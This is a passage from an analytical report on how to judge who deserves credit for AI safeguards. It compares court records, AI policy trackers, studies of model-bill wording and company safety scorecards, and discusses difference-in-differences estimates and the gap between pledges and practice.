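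The rules of evidence also discourage lawyers from asking why a company introduced a safeguard after an injury. In US federal courts, a party generally cannot use such a measure to prove that the defendant was negligent, and California has a similar rule. These rules are meant to let companies improve their products without creating evidence against themselves. Courts make exceptions, for instance when a company denies that the precaution was feasible. Still, a trial over harm in April 2025 may spend little time on why OpenAI released its controls that September.

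Judges can also order only some kinds of safeguards. Los Angeles Times' *Meta ordered by New Mexico judge to pay $567 million* (2026) notes that Judge Biedscheid did not require changes to Meta's recommendation algorithm, because that would probably have violated the First Amendment and Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Someone who studied only court orders would credit litigation with time limits, warnings and chatbot restrictions, but might miss algorithm changes that companies made to avoid being sued again.

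Settlements keep the most evidence from the public. TikTok and Snap settled before the Los Angeles trial, while Meta and Google went before jurors, who saw their internal documents. The public therefore learned more about Meta and Google, but that doesn't show whether their safeguards were better or worse than those of TikTok and Snap. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with several families, including the mother who had sued first. No jury will hear why Character.AI announced its protections for teenagers in December 2024, and the messages that could explain the decision will probably stay in the company's files.

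## What policy trackers and legislation databases can show

Policy trackers are databases that list and code laws, bills and other policy documents. They cover hundreds or thousands of documents, while court records cover a few decisions in much more detail. People often look in a tracker first to find out who introduced a safeguard. Trackers are reliable on some parts of a safeguard's history, but their editors choose which documents to include, and that choice can determine who appears to deserve the credit.

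### How the main trackers are built

AGORA, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive, comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a database of national AI policies. In the United States, the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) tracks state bills for lawmakers and their staff. Stanford University's annual AI Index counts AI laws but catalogues them in less detail.

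| Tracker | What counts as an entry | Who codes it | Coverage | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGORA | A law, regulation, standard or similar document that directly and substantively addresses AI | CSET and Purdue University annotators, with machine-drafted summaries | US federal documents since 2020; state and foreign documents as staff find them | About 1,000 documents |
| OECD | A policy initiative, such as a national strategy, funding programme or regulation | Mostly government officials, who describe their own country's policies | About 70 countries and territories, plus the EU | More than 1,000 initiatives |
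| NCSL | A state bill on AI | NCSL staff | All states, Washington DC and US territories | At least 3,502 entries |
| AI Index | A law that mentions AI | Stanford's team, by keyword search | National laws in over 100 countries, and US state laws | 131 US state laws passed in 2024 |

AGORA's methods are the best documented. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*, written by the CSET team that runs the archive, a screener decides whether a document is in scope, an annotator decides which of 77 codes apply, such as "bias" or "evaluation", and a second annotator reviews the result. *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, by Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, describes a test in which two pairs separately coded the same 21 documents. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is roughly what chance would produce, the pairs scored 0.83 overall but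 only 0.43 on the code they agreed on least, so a search by code can miss relevant documents.

NCSL's main list of AI legislation excludes laws solely about facial recognition, deepfakes or autonomous vehicles. beSpacific's *Artificial Intelligence 2025 Legislation* quotes a notice on NCSL's page that it tracks these laws separately. Someone using the main list to find the first state to require deepfake labels could easily pick the wrong one.

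Trackers also draw on one another. AGORA's screeners look for documents in the OECD's database and in a tracker run by IAPP, the privacy professionals' association. CAID, a University of Denver research team, checks its own state tracker against NCSL's and reports that it captures every bill that appears in both trackers. Any tracker would pass that test, because a bill it had missed would not appear in both. Because trackers share sources, agreement between two of them may provide only one piece of evidence, another instance of Galton's problem.

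A tracker's total depends largely on which bills it includes. For 2025, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, from MultiState, a company that monitors legislatures for clients, gives 1,200 state bills. IAPP (2026) reports that NCSL found 589 that dealt with the private sector, while Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) counted 210 that could affect how companies develop or deploy AI. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, cited the figure of 1,200 to argue that the states were pulling in fifty directions. The Institute for Family Studies responded with a MultiState count in which only 136 of 1,136 bills became law, and added that 26 of those laws directly regulated AI companies.

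The number of AI bills has kept growing. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by Engine, a group that lobbies for startups, reports more than 1,500 in the 2026 session. The rising total shows that legislators are more interested in AI, but it doesn't show that safeguards are increasing. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026), a study by Brown University and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), found that roughly 30% of AI bills focus on setting up task forces.

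### Dates, wording, status and spread

Trackers are good evidence of when a legislator proposed a measure, what the text required, whether it passed and where else similar measures appeared. *AI Watermarking* (2026) analyses 43 bills and laws on marking AI-generated content: 32 from 18 US states, ten from Congress and one from the EU. Only seven became law. New York's legislators introduced seven bills and passed none, while California's introduced five and passed two. Most of the unsuccessful bills lapsed when the legislative session ended, so their failure does not show that a majority opposed them.

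The same collection would mislead someone who wanted to know which government acted first, because it has no Chinese documents, and China's labelling rules took effect in January 2020, before any of the seven laws.

Many datasets keep only the latest version of a bill. SB 53's drafters removed a requirement for independent audits, and the final text does not show that the requirement existed or who objected to it. Status labels are also coarse. AGORA labels a document "Enacted" once officials have approved it, even if it has not yet taken effect, and the label does not show whether anyone enforces it.

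### Why the credit goes to governments

A database of laws credits governments for safeguards because governments issue the laws. Each AGORA record lists the authority that issued the document, which for SB 53 is California. A search for the first documentation requirement therefore leads to a legislature and misses the researchers who proposed model cards in 2018 and the companies that published system cards from 2022. Similarly, a search for frontier safety frameworks leads to California, although companies adopted them two years before the state required them.

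Nearly every entry in these databases would name a government whether legislators had invented every safeguard or copied them all from companies and researchers. Because the entries are equally likely to name a government in either case, the previous section's odds formula shows that those names are no evidence of who originated a safeguard.

Adding company documents would only partly solve the problem. AGORA already accepts some documents from private organisations, and its staff plan to add major corporate commitments. But a company may test its models for years before a law requires it to, and publish nothing that a screener could find.

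Most of these databases also omit lawsuits and many of the older laws behind them. AGORA's staff, for example, generally leave out laws that apply to everyone, such as the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The GDPR, which the Italian regulator relied on when it ordered changes to ChatGPT, is probably outside AGORA's scope for the same reason. Someone who used AGORA to explain ChatGPT's age check in Italy would therefore miss the main statute involved. Digital Policy Alert does better because it also records regulators' decisions and court rulings.

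A database's coding rules can determine which public body gets credit for a safeguard. Under the coding guide in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), coders record the sponsoring department as the actor instead of the national legislature. If a parliament forces a reluctant ministry to accept a testing duty, the dataset will list the ministry as the actor.

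### MIT's map of AGORA

The MIT AI Risk Initiative used a language model to classify AGORA's documents by who proposes each measure, who must comply, who enforces it and who monitors its effects. According to *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026), the project also scored each document from 1 to 3 on how fully it covers 24 kinds of risk and 14 economic sectors.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative cautions that its *AI Governance Map* covers about 1,000 documents, mostly English-language proposals from the US federal government, so its patterns do not represent the world. It also cautions that its language model tends to overstate what a document covers when the document contains governance-related language. The project defines "proposers" as those who draft a measure, which would normally leave ARC Evals, the nonprofit that originated frontier safety frameworks,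 without credit.

Over-attribution is especially harmful to claims about who was first. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 50 of 1,000 documents cover a topic, and that the model flags 90% of those and 10% of the others. It would flag 45 documents correctly and 95 wrongly. If the wrong ones are spread over time in the same way as the right ones, there is a 68% chance that the earliest flagged document is a mistake. Anyone who uses the map to find an originator should read the earliest documents in full.

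### Tracing wording into law

Comparing texts can reveal some of what trackers leave out, because drafters who borrow an idea often keep the original wording. The source might be a model bill (a template that legislators can adapt), a company's policy or a think tank's paper.

1. Establish when the possible source first circulated, including in draft.
2. Collect the bills that might have borrowed from it, with every dated version.
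3. Compare them sentence by sentence, and discount stock phrases that any drafter might use.
4. Look for an older text that both could have copied.
5. Look for contact between the source's authors and the bill's drafters.

Software can do much of the third step. Pham and colleagues compared 1,804 state and federal AI bills, introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025, with three model bills. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, a civil rights group, wrote one. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a network of conservative state legislators and businesses, wrote another, and Workday, which makes human resources software, reportedly developed the third. The researchers scored pairs of sentences by how many edits it would take to turn one into the other, and called a bill highly similar to a model bill if at least ten of the model bill's sentences had a match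 of 80% or better.

| Model bill | Similar bills, 2023 | 2024 | 2025 to mid-April | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

These are at most 25 bills, or 1.4% of the sample. *Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, a conference paper on more than 600 state bills, likewise reports that copying between states is rare and mostly confined to definitions. Most AI bills therefore probably do not come from a shared template, although the software cannot detect an idea that a drafter has borrowed and rewritten.

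The number of bills linked to Workday depends on the counting method. The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI* reported that the company had promoted its model legislation in state after state, and identified six bills with similar text. Pham and colleagues' threshold excluded one of the six, from Connecticut, and added one from Oklahoma. CWA (2026), a union that opposes the bills, says legislators introduced them in at least 11 states. The union may also be counting bills that share Workday's approach but not its wording.

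The 12 bills that resemble the Lawyers' Committee's model show why shared wording does not prove cause. The group released its model in December 2023, yet four of the bills date from that year. Their drafters could not have borrowed from the model before its release unless they saw an early copy. Legislators may have added the language later, since Pham and colleagues analysed only the current version of each bill. The bills and the model may instead draw on a common source, such as the federal privacy bill of 2022, which also had provisions on civil rights and algorithms. Dated versions of the four bills would help to settle the question.

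Many laws can share identical wording because they have a common source. *How Do Regulations and Technology Affect Service Allocation and Market Structure?* (2024) reports that 41% of the states that require private insurers to cover telehealth on equal terms use the same undefined phrase. Comparing two of those states' laws would suggest that one had copied the other, when both probably drew on the same template.

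Even proof that a bill copied a template shows only where its wording came from. The AI Civil Rights Act, which a senator introduced in September 2024, follows the Lawyers' Committee's model almost line by line but omits its section on data security. Pham and colleagues describe the model as the explicit foundation of the Act, and the Lawyers' Committee and the ACLU endorsed the bill. This is about as strong as evidence of authorship gets, but Congress did not pass the bill, so the model produced no safeguard there. If Congress had passed it, the analyst would still have to ask whether legislators would have used another template without this one.

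Text comparison is most useful when it reveals a contributor that a tracker would omit. Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education*, examined what 35 states and Puerto Rico tell schools about AI. Wyoming's document copies a template from TeachAI, a nonprofit initiative, word for word, and Utah and West Virginia adapted the same template. A list of issuing bodies would show only the three education departments. Shared wording alone does not show who influenced whom, but 28 of the 36 documents cite TeachAI, which points to it as the source.

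### Who first required bias checks on hiring software?

Two trackers can differ on the same provision, such as a duty on employers to have hiring software checked for bias. An NCSL report on AI at work cites Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act of 2019 as an example of a state law on bias in hiring tools. But the 2019 Act required employers only to tell applicants that software would analyse their video interviews, explain how it worked and get their consent, and it did not require anyone to test the software.

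AGORA's codebook illustrates the "bias" code with a clause that forbids employers to use an automated hiring tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. Arnold and colleagues do not name the law, but the wording closely matches New York City's Local Law 144, which the city council passed in November 2021. NCSL's bill lists cover states, so they would not include a city law.

| Question | Answer from NCSL's state lists | Answer from AGORA |
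|---|---|---|
| Who first regulated AI in hiring? | Illinois, 2019 | New York City, 2021, unless staff have added the Illinois Act |
| Who first required a check for bias? | Colorado, 2024 | New York City, 2021 |

Colorado appears because its 2024 AI Act required employers to assess high-risk systems for discrimination. A third tracker, from the law firm Steptoe (2026), could give a different answer. It covers only California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New York and Virginia, so it could not list Colorado or New York City.

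On the narrower question, New York City has the better claim to be the first American jurisdiction with such a duty. MultiState's *What States Have Learned from NYC's AI Hiring Law* reports that most of the 31 AI employment bills it was following in eight states used the city's law as their template. A states-only tracker could include all 31 bills but would omit the law on which most of them were modeled.

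Neither tracker shows whether companies were already doing such checks. A council member introduced the bill in February 2020. HireVue, which sells hiring software, published the results of an outside audit in January 2021, ten months before the council voted. The city may have codified an existing practice, but HireVue may also have been preparing for the law or trying to influence it.

Trackers also don't show enforcement, and they record a law as enacted whether or not employers comply. When Lucas Wright and colleagues looked for the required audits in a 2024 study, only 18 of 391 employers had posted one. Some of the others may not have been covered, because the law leaves employers considerable room to decide whether their software counts.

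## What company safety scorecards can show

A scorecard is a published rating of companies against a fixed list of safety or transparency indicators. Unlike policy trackers, which start from the governments that required a safeguard, scorecards start from companies. People often use these ratings to award credit, and might credit a pledge if the companies that signed it outscore those that did not. Whether that credit is justified depends on how the scorers produced the numbers and on what the same companies would have scored without the pledge.

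### How documents become numbers

Sixteen companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024. Wang and colleagues checked in four steps whether the companies had kept them.

1. They wrote the indicators. The commitments were too vague to score, so they split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators worded as closely as possible to the original text. A promise about societal risks, for example, became four indicators on trust and safety teams, safety research, privacy and children.
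2. They collected what each company had published by 31 December 2024 and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis.
3. Two of them separately gave every company 0 or 1 on every indicator, which made 480 scores, and the whole team settled the disagreements.
4. They added up the points. A company's total is the percentage of the 30 indicators it satisfied.

Two scoring rules strongly affect the results. A company gets a point only if the scorers find public evidence, so one that protects its models well but doesn't disclose this scores zero. But only one of the eight commitments required companies to report anything publicly. A company that makes no audio or images also gets full marks for watermarking. Fourteen of the sixteen companies scored 100% on that commitment, although only eight had audio or visual models.

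The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (75.6%). Two people who each awarded points about half the time would agree on roughly 50% by chance. Corrected for chance, the scorers' agreement was about 0.5, on the same scale where AGORA's coders reached 0.83. Much of the disagreement came from the commitments' wording, since nobody had defined what counts as "advancing privacy".

Weighting matters less here. Each commitment has two to seven indicators, so public reporting, which has seven, counts 3.5 times as much as rewarding outsiders who report flaws, which has two. Giving the eight commitments equal weight lowers the mean score from 53% to 49% and puts Microsoft ahead of Google, but OpenAI stays first and Apple last.

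### The White House commitments

The mean score was 53.3%, and scores ranged from 13.3% (Apple) to 83.3% (OpenAI). The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6%. Apple signed alone in July 2024. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most capable models, averaged 74.4%, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7%.

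The gap between early and late signatories is almost the same finding as the gap between Forum members and outsiders, because the July signatories were the six Forum members and Inflection. Inflection scored 36.7%, below the September average, so there is no sign that signing early went with a higher score outside the Forum, though one company is very little evidence. Forum membership also earned points directly, because one indicator covers whether a company takes part in a body that shares information about risks, and most companies that satisfied it did so through the Forum.

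Wang and colleagues give two different averages for the security of model weights, 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results. Palantir accounts for the whole difference. Their text lists it among eleven companies that scored zero, while their tables give it full marks. The overall mean of 53.3% and the September average of 44.6% are correct only if Palantir has full marks, so 22.9% fits the rest of the study and 17% is probably left over from an earlier draft. The arithmetic doesn't show whether Palantir deserved full marks. Neither average measures how secure the weights are, because companies have good reasons not to disclose their security arrangements.

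### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute relies on expert judgement instead of yes-or-no answers. For the Summer 2026 edition of its index, it collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a survey of the companies. It organised the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance. Seven reviewers graded the companies in each domain against an absolute standard, and each chose how to weight the indicators. The institute publishes only the average grades.

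| Company | Winter 2025 score | Summer 2026 score | Summer 2026 grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | not rated | 0.33 | F |

The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on a scale from F (0 points) to A+ (4.3 points). It gave Anthropic its best mark, a B+, for sharing information, but no company got more than a D+ for existential safety, which concerns plans for controlling systems far more capable than today's.

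Small changes in these scores mean little. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C because its score fell by 0.03. If all seven reviewers graded all six domains, and the domains counted equally, one reviewer could cause that drop by lowering one domain's grade by slightly more than a letter. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, but in the Future of Life Institute's Winter 2025 edition only 0.19 points separated fourth place from eighth. xAI's fall of 0.52 is harder to attribute to chance.

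One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, founded and runs Encode, which sponsored SB 53. An analyst who cites the index as evidence that SB 53 worked should mention this, though it is no reason to distrust her grades.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The third scorecard, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), rates only what companies disclose. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, from the sources of their training data to how people use their models. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the research team compiled reports on the other six. Two scorers agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 initial scores, and every company could then comment on its scores.

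The mean score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, but only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. The team wrote 55 new ones and produced the other 36 by rewording, splitting or merging old ones. It also deliberately made some indicators stricter. For example, a company could earn a point in 2024 by clearly describing several things its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically optimised in the later stages of training.

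The set of companies scored also changed. Nine of the 13 had taken part in 2024, and those nine averaged 49 in 2025. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5, so adding them accounts for about half of the fall in the mean. The nine returning companies fell by five or six points on average, though IBM rose from 64 to 95 and Mistral dropped from 55 to 18.

Some companies did become more secretive. The best evidence comes from the indicators that stayed the same from 2024 to 2025, not from the headline drop of 17 points. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the provider of its computing power, and AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, said that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process). Neither company disclosed this information in 2025.

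### Scoring safety frameworks alone

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, scores twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The researchers took marks off for phrases such as "we may consider". G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, came third with 24%, and the researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped write its framework.

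SaferAI researchers scored Meta (21%) just ahead of Google DeepMind (20%), while the Future of Life Institute puts Google DeepMind well ahead. An older scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The SaferAI researchers say the results differ because they assessed only the companies' frameworks, not model cards, safety research or other evidence. Anyone who calls one company "safer" than another because of its score therefore needs to state which documents the scorers read.

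### Why a high score does not identify a cause

Companies choose whether to sign a pledge, and those with strong safety practices have less to lose by signing. Wang and colleagues favour this explanation for the gap in scores between the July and September signatories, because both groups had more than 15 months to publish documents before the scoring. They suggest that the early group's practices fitted the commitments better to begin with, which would mean that those practices explain the gap more than signing does.

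Companies may also have earned some points for practices that began before the pledge. They first signed in July 2023, but the team's automated search covered everything since January. A company could therefore earn a point for a testing programme it had set up that spring, even though the commitment did not prompt it.

Wan and colleagues report that companies that had signed at least part of the EU Code of Practice scored 11.2 points higher than the others. They think the Code had hardly affected disclosure, because the EU published it midway through their project and could not yet impose penalties. IBM alone accounts for most of the gap, which shrinks to about four points without it.

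Companies can also influence the list they are scored against. On 27 October 2023 the British government published 42 recommended practices for AI safety, and six companies published their safety policies the same day at its request. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues scored the policies against the list, and Anthropic came first with 82%. The companies cannot have written their policies in response to the published list, although officials may have told them beforehand what to cover. One of the list's nine categories was "responsible capability scaling", and Anthropic was the only company that had already published a policy of this kind. Its high score in that category may show that the government adopted an idea Anthropic was already using.

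### Comparing changes instead of levels

A method called difference in differences removes lasting differences between two groups by comparing how much each one changed:

estimated effect = (signatories after − signatories before) − (others after − others before)

Suppose signatories' safety scores rise from 40 to 60 after a pledge, while other companies' scores rise from 35 to 50. The pledge's estimated effect is (60 − 40) − (50 − 35) = 20 − 15 = 5 points. Comparing only the final scores would give 10 points, but 5 of those points were there before anyone signed. Counting only the signatories' gain would give 20 points, although the other companies gained 15 without signing.

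The estimate is correct only if both groups would have risen by the same amount without the pledge, which economists call the parallel trends assumption. If the signatories were larger companies that were already expanding their safety teams, they might have risen by 20 points anyway, in which case the pledge achieved nothing. The estimate can also be too low. If the others gained 5 of their 15 points by copying the signatories, the pledge was worth 10 points to the signatories, twice the estimate. Similarly, a company that improves before signing because it expects regulation raises its own starting score, which lowers the estimate.

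Several rounds of scores from before the pledge would help, because groups that had been moving together would probably have continued to do so. The scorers also need to use the same indicators each time and to include companies that never signed. None of the four scorecards meets all these conditions:

| Scorecard | Rounds | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | One | Every company had signed, and nobody scored them beforehand |
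| Future of Life Institute | Four since 2024 | The companies and indicators changed, and the reviewers' grades are confidential |
| Wan and colleagues | Three since 2023 | The indicators changed in 2025, and the way of collecting evidence changed in 2024 |
| *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* | Two | The first round also scored documents other than frameworks |

The Transparency Index comes closest, with six companies scored in all three rounds and nine in the last two. The formula can be applied to those nine to estimate the effect of the EU Code. Seven of them signed it, and their scores fell by an average of 2.4 points between 2024 and 2025. The two that did not sign were Meta, whose score fell by 29 points, and AI21 Labs, whose score fell slightly. If "slightly" means ten points at most, their average fall was between 14.5 and 19.5 points. The formula therefore gives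 an estimate that the Code raised scores by 12 to 17 points, although the people who compiled the scores believe it had barely any effect.

Almost all of that estimate comes from Meta, which published no technical report for its 2025 model, Llama 4. With only two companies in the comparison group, one company's decision can look like the effect of a policy. The calculation is still useful as a warning, because a reader who saw only the result would have had no reason to doubt it.

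Someone could build a better test from old documents. Wang and colleagues quoted their indicators from a fixed text and published their search scripts and scores, so a new team could score what each company had published by June 2023, just before the first signatures, and again by a later date. If the team also scored developers that never signed, such as xAI and Mistral, it would have all four numbers in the formula. The main risk is that companies often take down old pages, which would make the earlier scores look too low and the improvement too large.

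### When an index names a cause

Scorers sometimes explain their ratings. The Future of Life Institute writes that the rating it gave each of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership". If so, Chinese regulators deserve most of the credit for any safeguards that earned these companies points.

The detailed grades give some support to the view that Chinese companies did what regulators required and little more. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud did best on current harms, where both got a C- and Meta got a D-. The two Chinese companies failed in risk assessment and existential safety. This roughly fits Chinese regulation, since the rules on labelling AI-generated content deal with present harms.

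But the institute uses the same sentence for all three companies, and DeepSeek scored only about half as high as the other two. Rules that apply to all three cannot explain that difference. All three also scored lower in Summer 2026 than in Winter 2025, so something other than stable rules affects the scores, perhaps two new indicators on current harms or stricter grading. Mistral came last even though the EU regulates AI more heavily than most governments, which suggests that strict regulation does not guarantee a good rating. But Mistral may not be a fair comparison, because EU enforcement had not begun when the institute collected its evidence.

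The sentence appears among recommendations to the companies and has no comparison behind it, so it is best treated as expert opinion. One of the reviewers, Yi Zeng, directs an AI safety institute in Beijing and probably knows the rules well, but the grades are confidential, so readers cannot tell whether the sentence reflects his view. As with OpenAI's age checks in Italy, an analyst could test the claim by checking whether the three companies drop the safeguards outside China.

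### When companies respond to being scored

A scorecard can also cause the behaviour it measures. The Future of Life Institute publishes its index partly to pressure companies through their reputations. Cumming (2025) announced in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that five companies had taken part in the institute's survey for the first time. They may have wanted better grades, but answering a survey takes little effort and doesn't show whether they changed their safeguards.

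An older index, Ranking Digital Rights, has scored technology and telecommunications companies since 2015 on how well they respect users' rights. According to Wang and colleagues, Kogen (2024) studied its 2018 edition using internal documents and interviews with representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups. Kogen found that the index helped social movements by giving them clear, newsworthy information that they could use in different ways. This supports crediting the index with strengthening campaigners, who may then have influenced companies, but it does not establish that companies disclosed more because of their scores.

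The Transparency Index provides much better evidence of that. Its first edition, in October 2023, used only information that companies had already published, and the average score was 37. The second edition, in May 2024, kept the same 100 indicators but asked companies to submit reports. Fourteen did, and the average rose to 58. On average, each company disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators. That information first appeared in reports the companies wrote for the index, so the index is very likely the reason it came out when it did, unless all these companies were about to publish the same facts anyway.

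In 2025, companies again responded to their initial scores. They clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators, and their scores rose by an average of 9.7 points. IBM's wording is especially good evidence of the scorecard's influence, because almost every IBM disclosure follows the format of sample answers the team had supplied. IBM also reported that its model had cost about $10 million to build. Only one other company, Writer, disclosed this cost in any form. But IBM and Writer mainly sell to other businesses, which want to know what they are buying, so their customers may deserve some of the credit.

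Wan and colleagues also credit their index with prompting new disclosures about how companies protect model weights. Eight of their 13 companies described such measures, while Wang and colleagues had found no public description of them from most of the White House signatories at the end of 2024. The comparison exaggerates the change, because only six companies appear in both studies and the two teams asked different questions. The studies are also not independent, since Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both.

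A public ranking like the index may prompt a minimum of disclosure without making companies keep it up. Half as many companies wrote reports in 2025 as in 2024. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. The five Forum members that the team scored all landed in the middle of the ranking, and Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid the bottom but have little reason to aim for the top.

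Companies also earn credit more for disclosure than for conduct. In 2024, several gained points by stating that they did not use human workers to create training data. This was new information for the public, but the companies had not changed how they built their models.

Company-written reports scored about twice as high as those the team compiled, but the gap overstates the effect of taking part, because companies willing to write a report tend to be more open anyway. The team checked this with six indicators that writing a report could not improve, since they depend on things the public can see, such as released code or terms of use. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points out of six, and the others 3.5, a much smaller difference than on the full index.

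The index's effect is hard to measure because there is no proper comparison group. Even the companies that did not write reports received their scores and could respond. With so few developers, comparing indicators may work better than comparing companies. The team could announce half of a new set of indicators in advance, keep the other half secret until it had finished scoring, and use difference in differences to compare how much companies improved on each half. If they improved more on the announced half, the index would probably be the cause.

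The next edition will need a test of this kind. Wan and colleagues expect scores on training data to rise because the EU now requires developers to publish a summary of the data they use. They also aligned their 2025 indicators with the EU's template for that summary. The law and the index will therefore push companies to disclose the same facts, and a higher score alone will not show whether the law or the index caused the change.

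## Commitments on paper and safeguards in practice

Scorecards mostly rate what companies write down, and a company can write down a safeguard without using it. Sociologists call a lasting gap between an organisation's formal policy and what it does decoupling. The idea comes from *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), in which John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many policies because regulators, professions and customers expect them, and that looking legitimate helps an organisation survive whether or not the policy improves its work. Strictly following every such policy would disrupt the work, so organisations let practice differ from policy and avoid close inspection. In one of their examples, hospitals present themselves as treating patients, which is easier to demonstrate than curing them.

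Decoupling can happen without dishonesty, since managers may sincerely believe that staff follow the policy. A company that promises a test in May and finishes building it in October has delayed rather than decoupled, so an analyst should allow a reasonable time before judging.

### A ladder of evidence

An analyst can rank the evidence for a safeguard on a ladder with five rungs, each of which supports a different claim to credit.

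| Rung | Typical evidence | Credit it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | A speech, press release or signed pledge | Making the promise, and influencing anyone who copied it |
| Written into policy | A published rule that names a trigger and a responsible person | Making the promise harder to drop |
| Carried out | Dated logs, a changed product, a release that the company held back | Taking the protective step |
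| Checked by an outsider | A report by someone free to publish bad news | Taking the step, with more confidence; the checker earns a share if the company would otherwise have lapsed |
| Shown to reduce harm | Fewer or milder incidents than there would have been without it | A share of the harm avoided |

The but-for test still applies on every rung, because a company may carry out a measure it would have taken without the pledge. The ladder ranks evidence rather than merit, and a company can carry out a safeguard it never announced.

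OpenAI has partly kept its recent promise to admit outside evaluators. On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman pledged to match Anthropic's offer to give independent evaluators employee-level access. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of groups but argued that their access falls short of what Altman had promised.

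In one such check, six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, but not findings simply because they are unfavourable. They may publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, they can report that it refused. A favourable report would therefore be good evidence about the logs and models that Apollo tested, but weaker evidence about matters that only employees know.

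Evidence that safeguards against catastrophe reduce harm is rare, because there has been no catastrophe to compare with, and outside reviewers often don't look for it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for a third-party review about once a year, but the reviewers will assess whether the company followed its procedures, not the results. A perfect review would show that Anthropic did what it said, which is a necessary step towards showing that this made anyone safer.

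### When organisations keep their pledges

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, tested when pledges turn into practice. They studied a sample of US industrial facilities subject to the federal Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had committed to self-regulation under an Environmental Protection Agency programme that reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. Short and Toffel examined how the facilities' compliance practices and results varied with their legal environment.

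Facilities were more likely to keep their commitments when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had not pledged under an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with a poor record of compliance were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace traditional enforcement. The findings concern factories, whose emissions inspectors can measure, so they are better evidence of the direction of these effects among AI developers than of how large the effects would be.

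The results make it harder to decide how much credit a government threat deserves for a voluntary safeguard. Threats do produce pledges. *Coerced Confessions* (2008), by the same two researchers, found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations after a recent inspection or enforcement action. But a company that pledges because of a threat may be less likely to keep its pledge.

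Suppose 20 of 100 companies would pledge without a threat, and 15 of them would keep the pledge. Under a threat, 60 would pledge and 27 would keep it. The share keeping the pledge would fall from 75% to 45%, but the threat would produce 12 more working safeguards. It would reduce the number of working safeguards only if fewer than 15 of the 60 companies kept the pledge, a rate below 25%.

Whoever made the threat deserves credit for those 12 safeguards, not for the 40 additional pledges. A threat could also lower the average in two ways. It might draw in reluctant companies, which removes no safeguards. Or it might weaken the motives of companies that would have acted willingly, by turning a matter of principle into a matter of avoiding punishment. The second effect destroys safeguards that would have existed anyway, so an analyst must subtract those losses from the threat's credit. The analyst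 can find them only by looking at the willing companies separately.

Close inspection does not raise the same difficulty, because it affects what happens after a pledge is made. A government that uses the threat of a law to get a pledge and then stops inspecting gives up the tool that helps ensure the pledge is kept. Héritier and Eckert found this pattern in two European industries.

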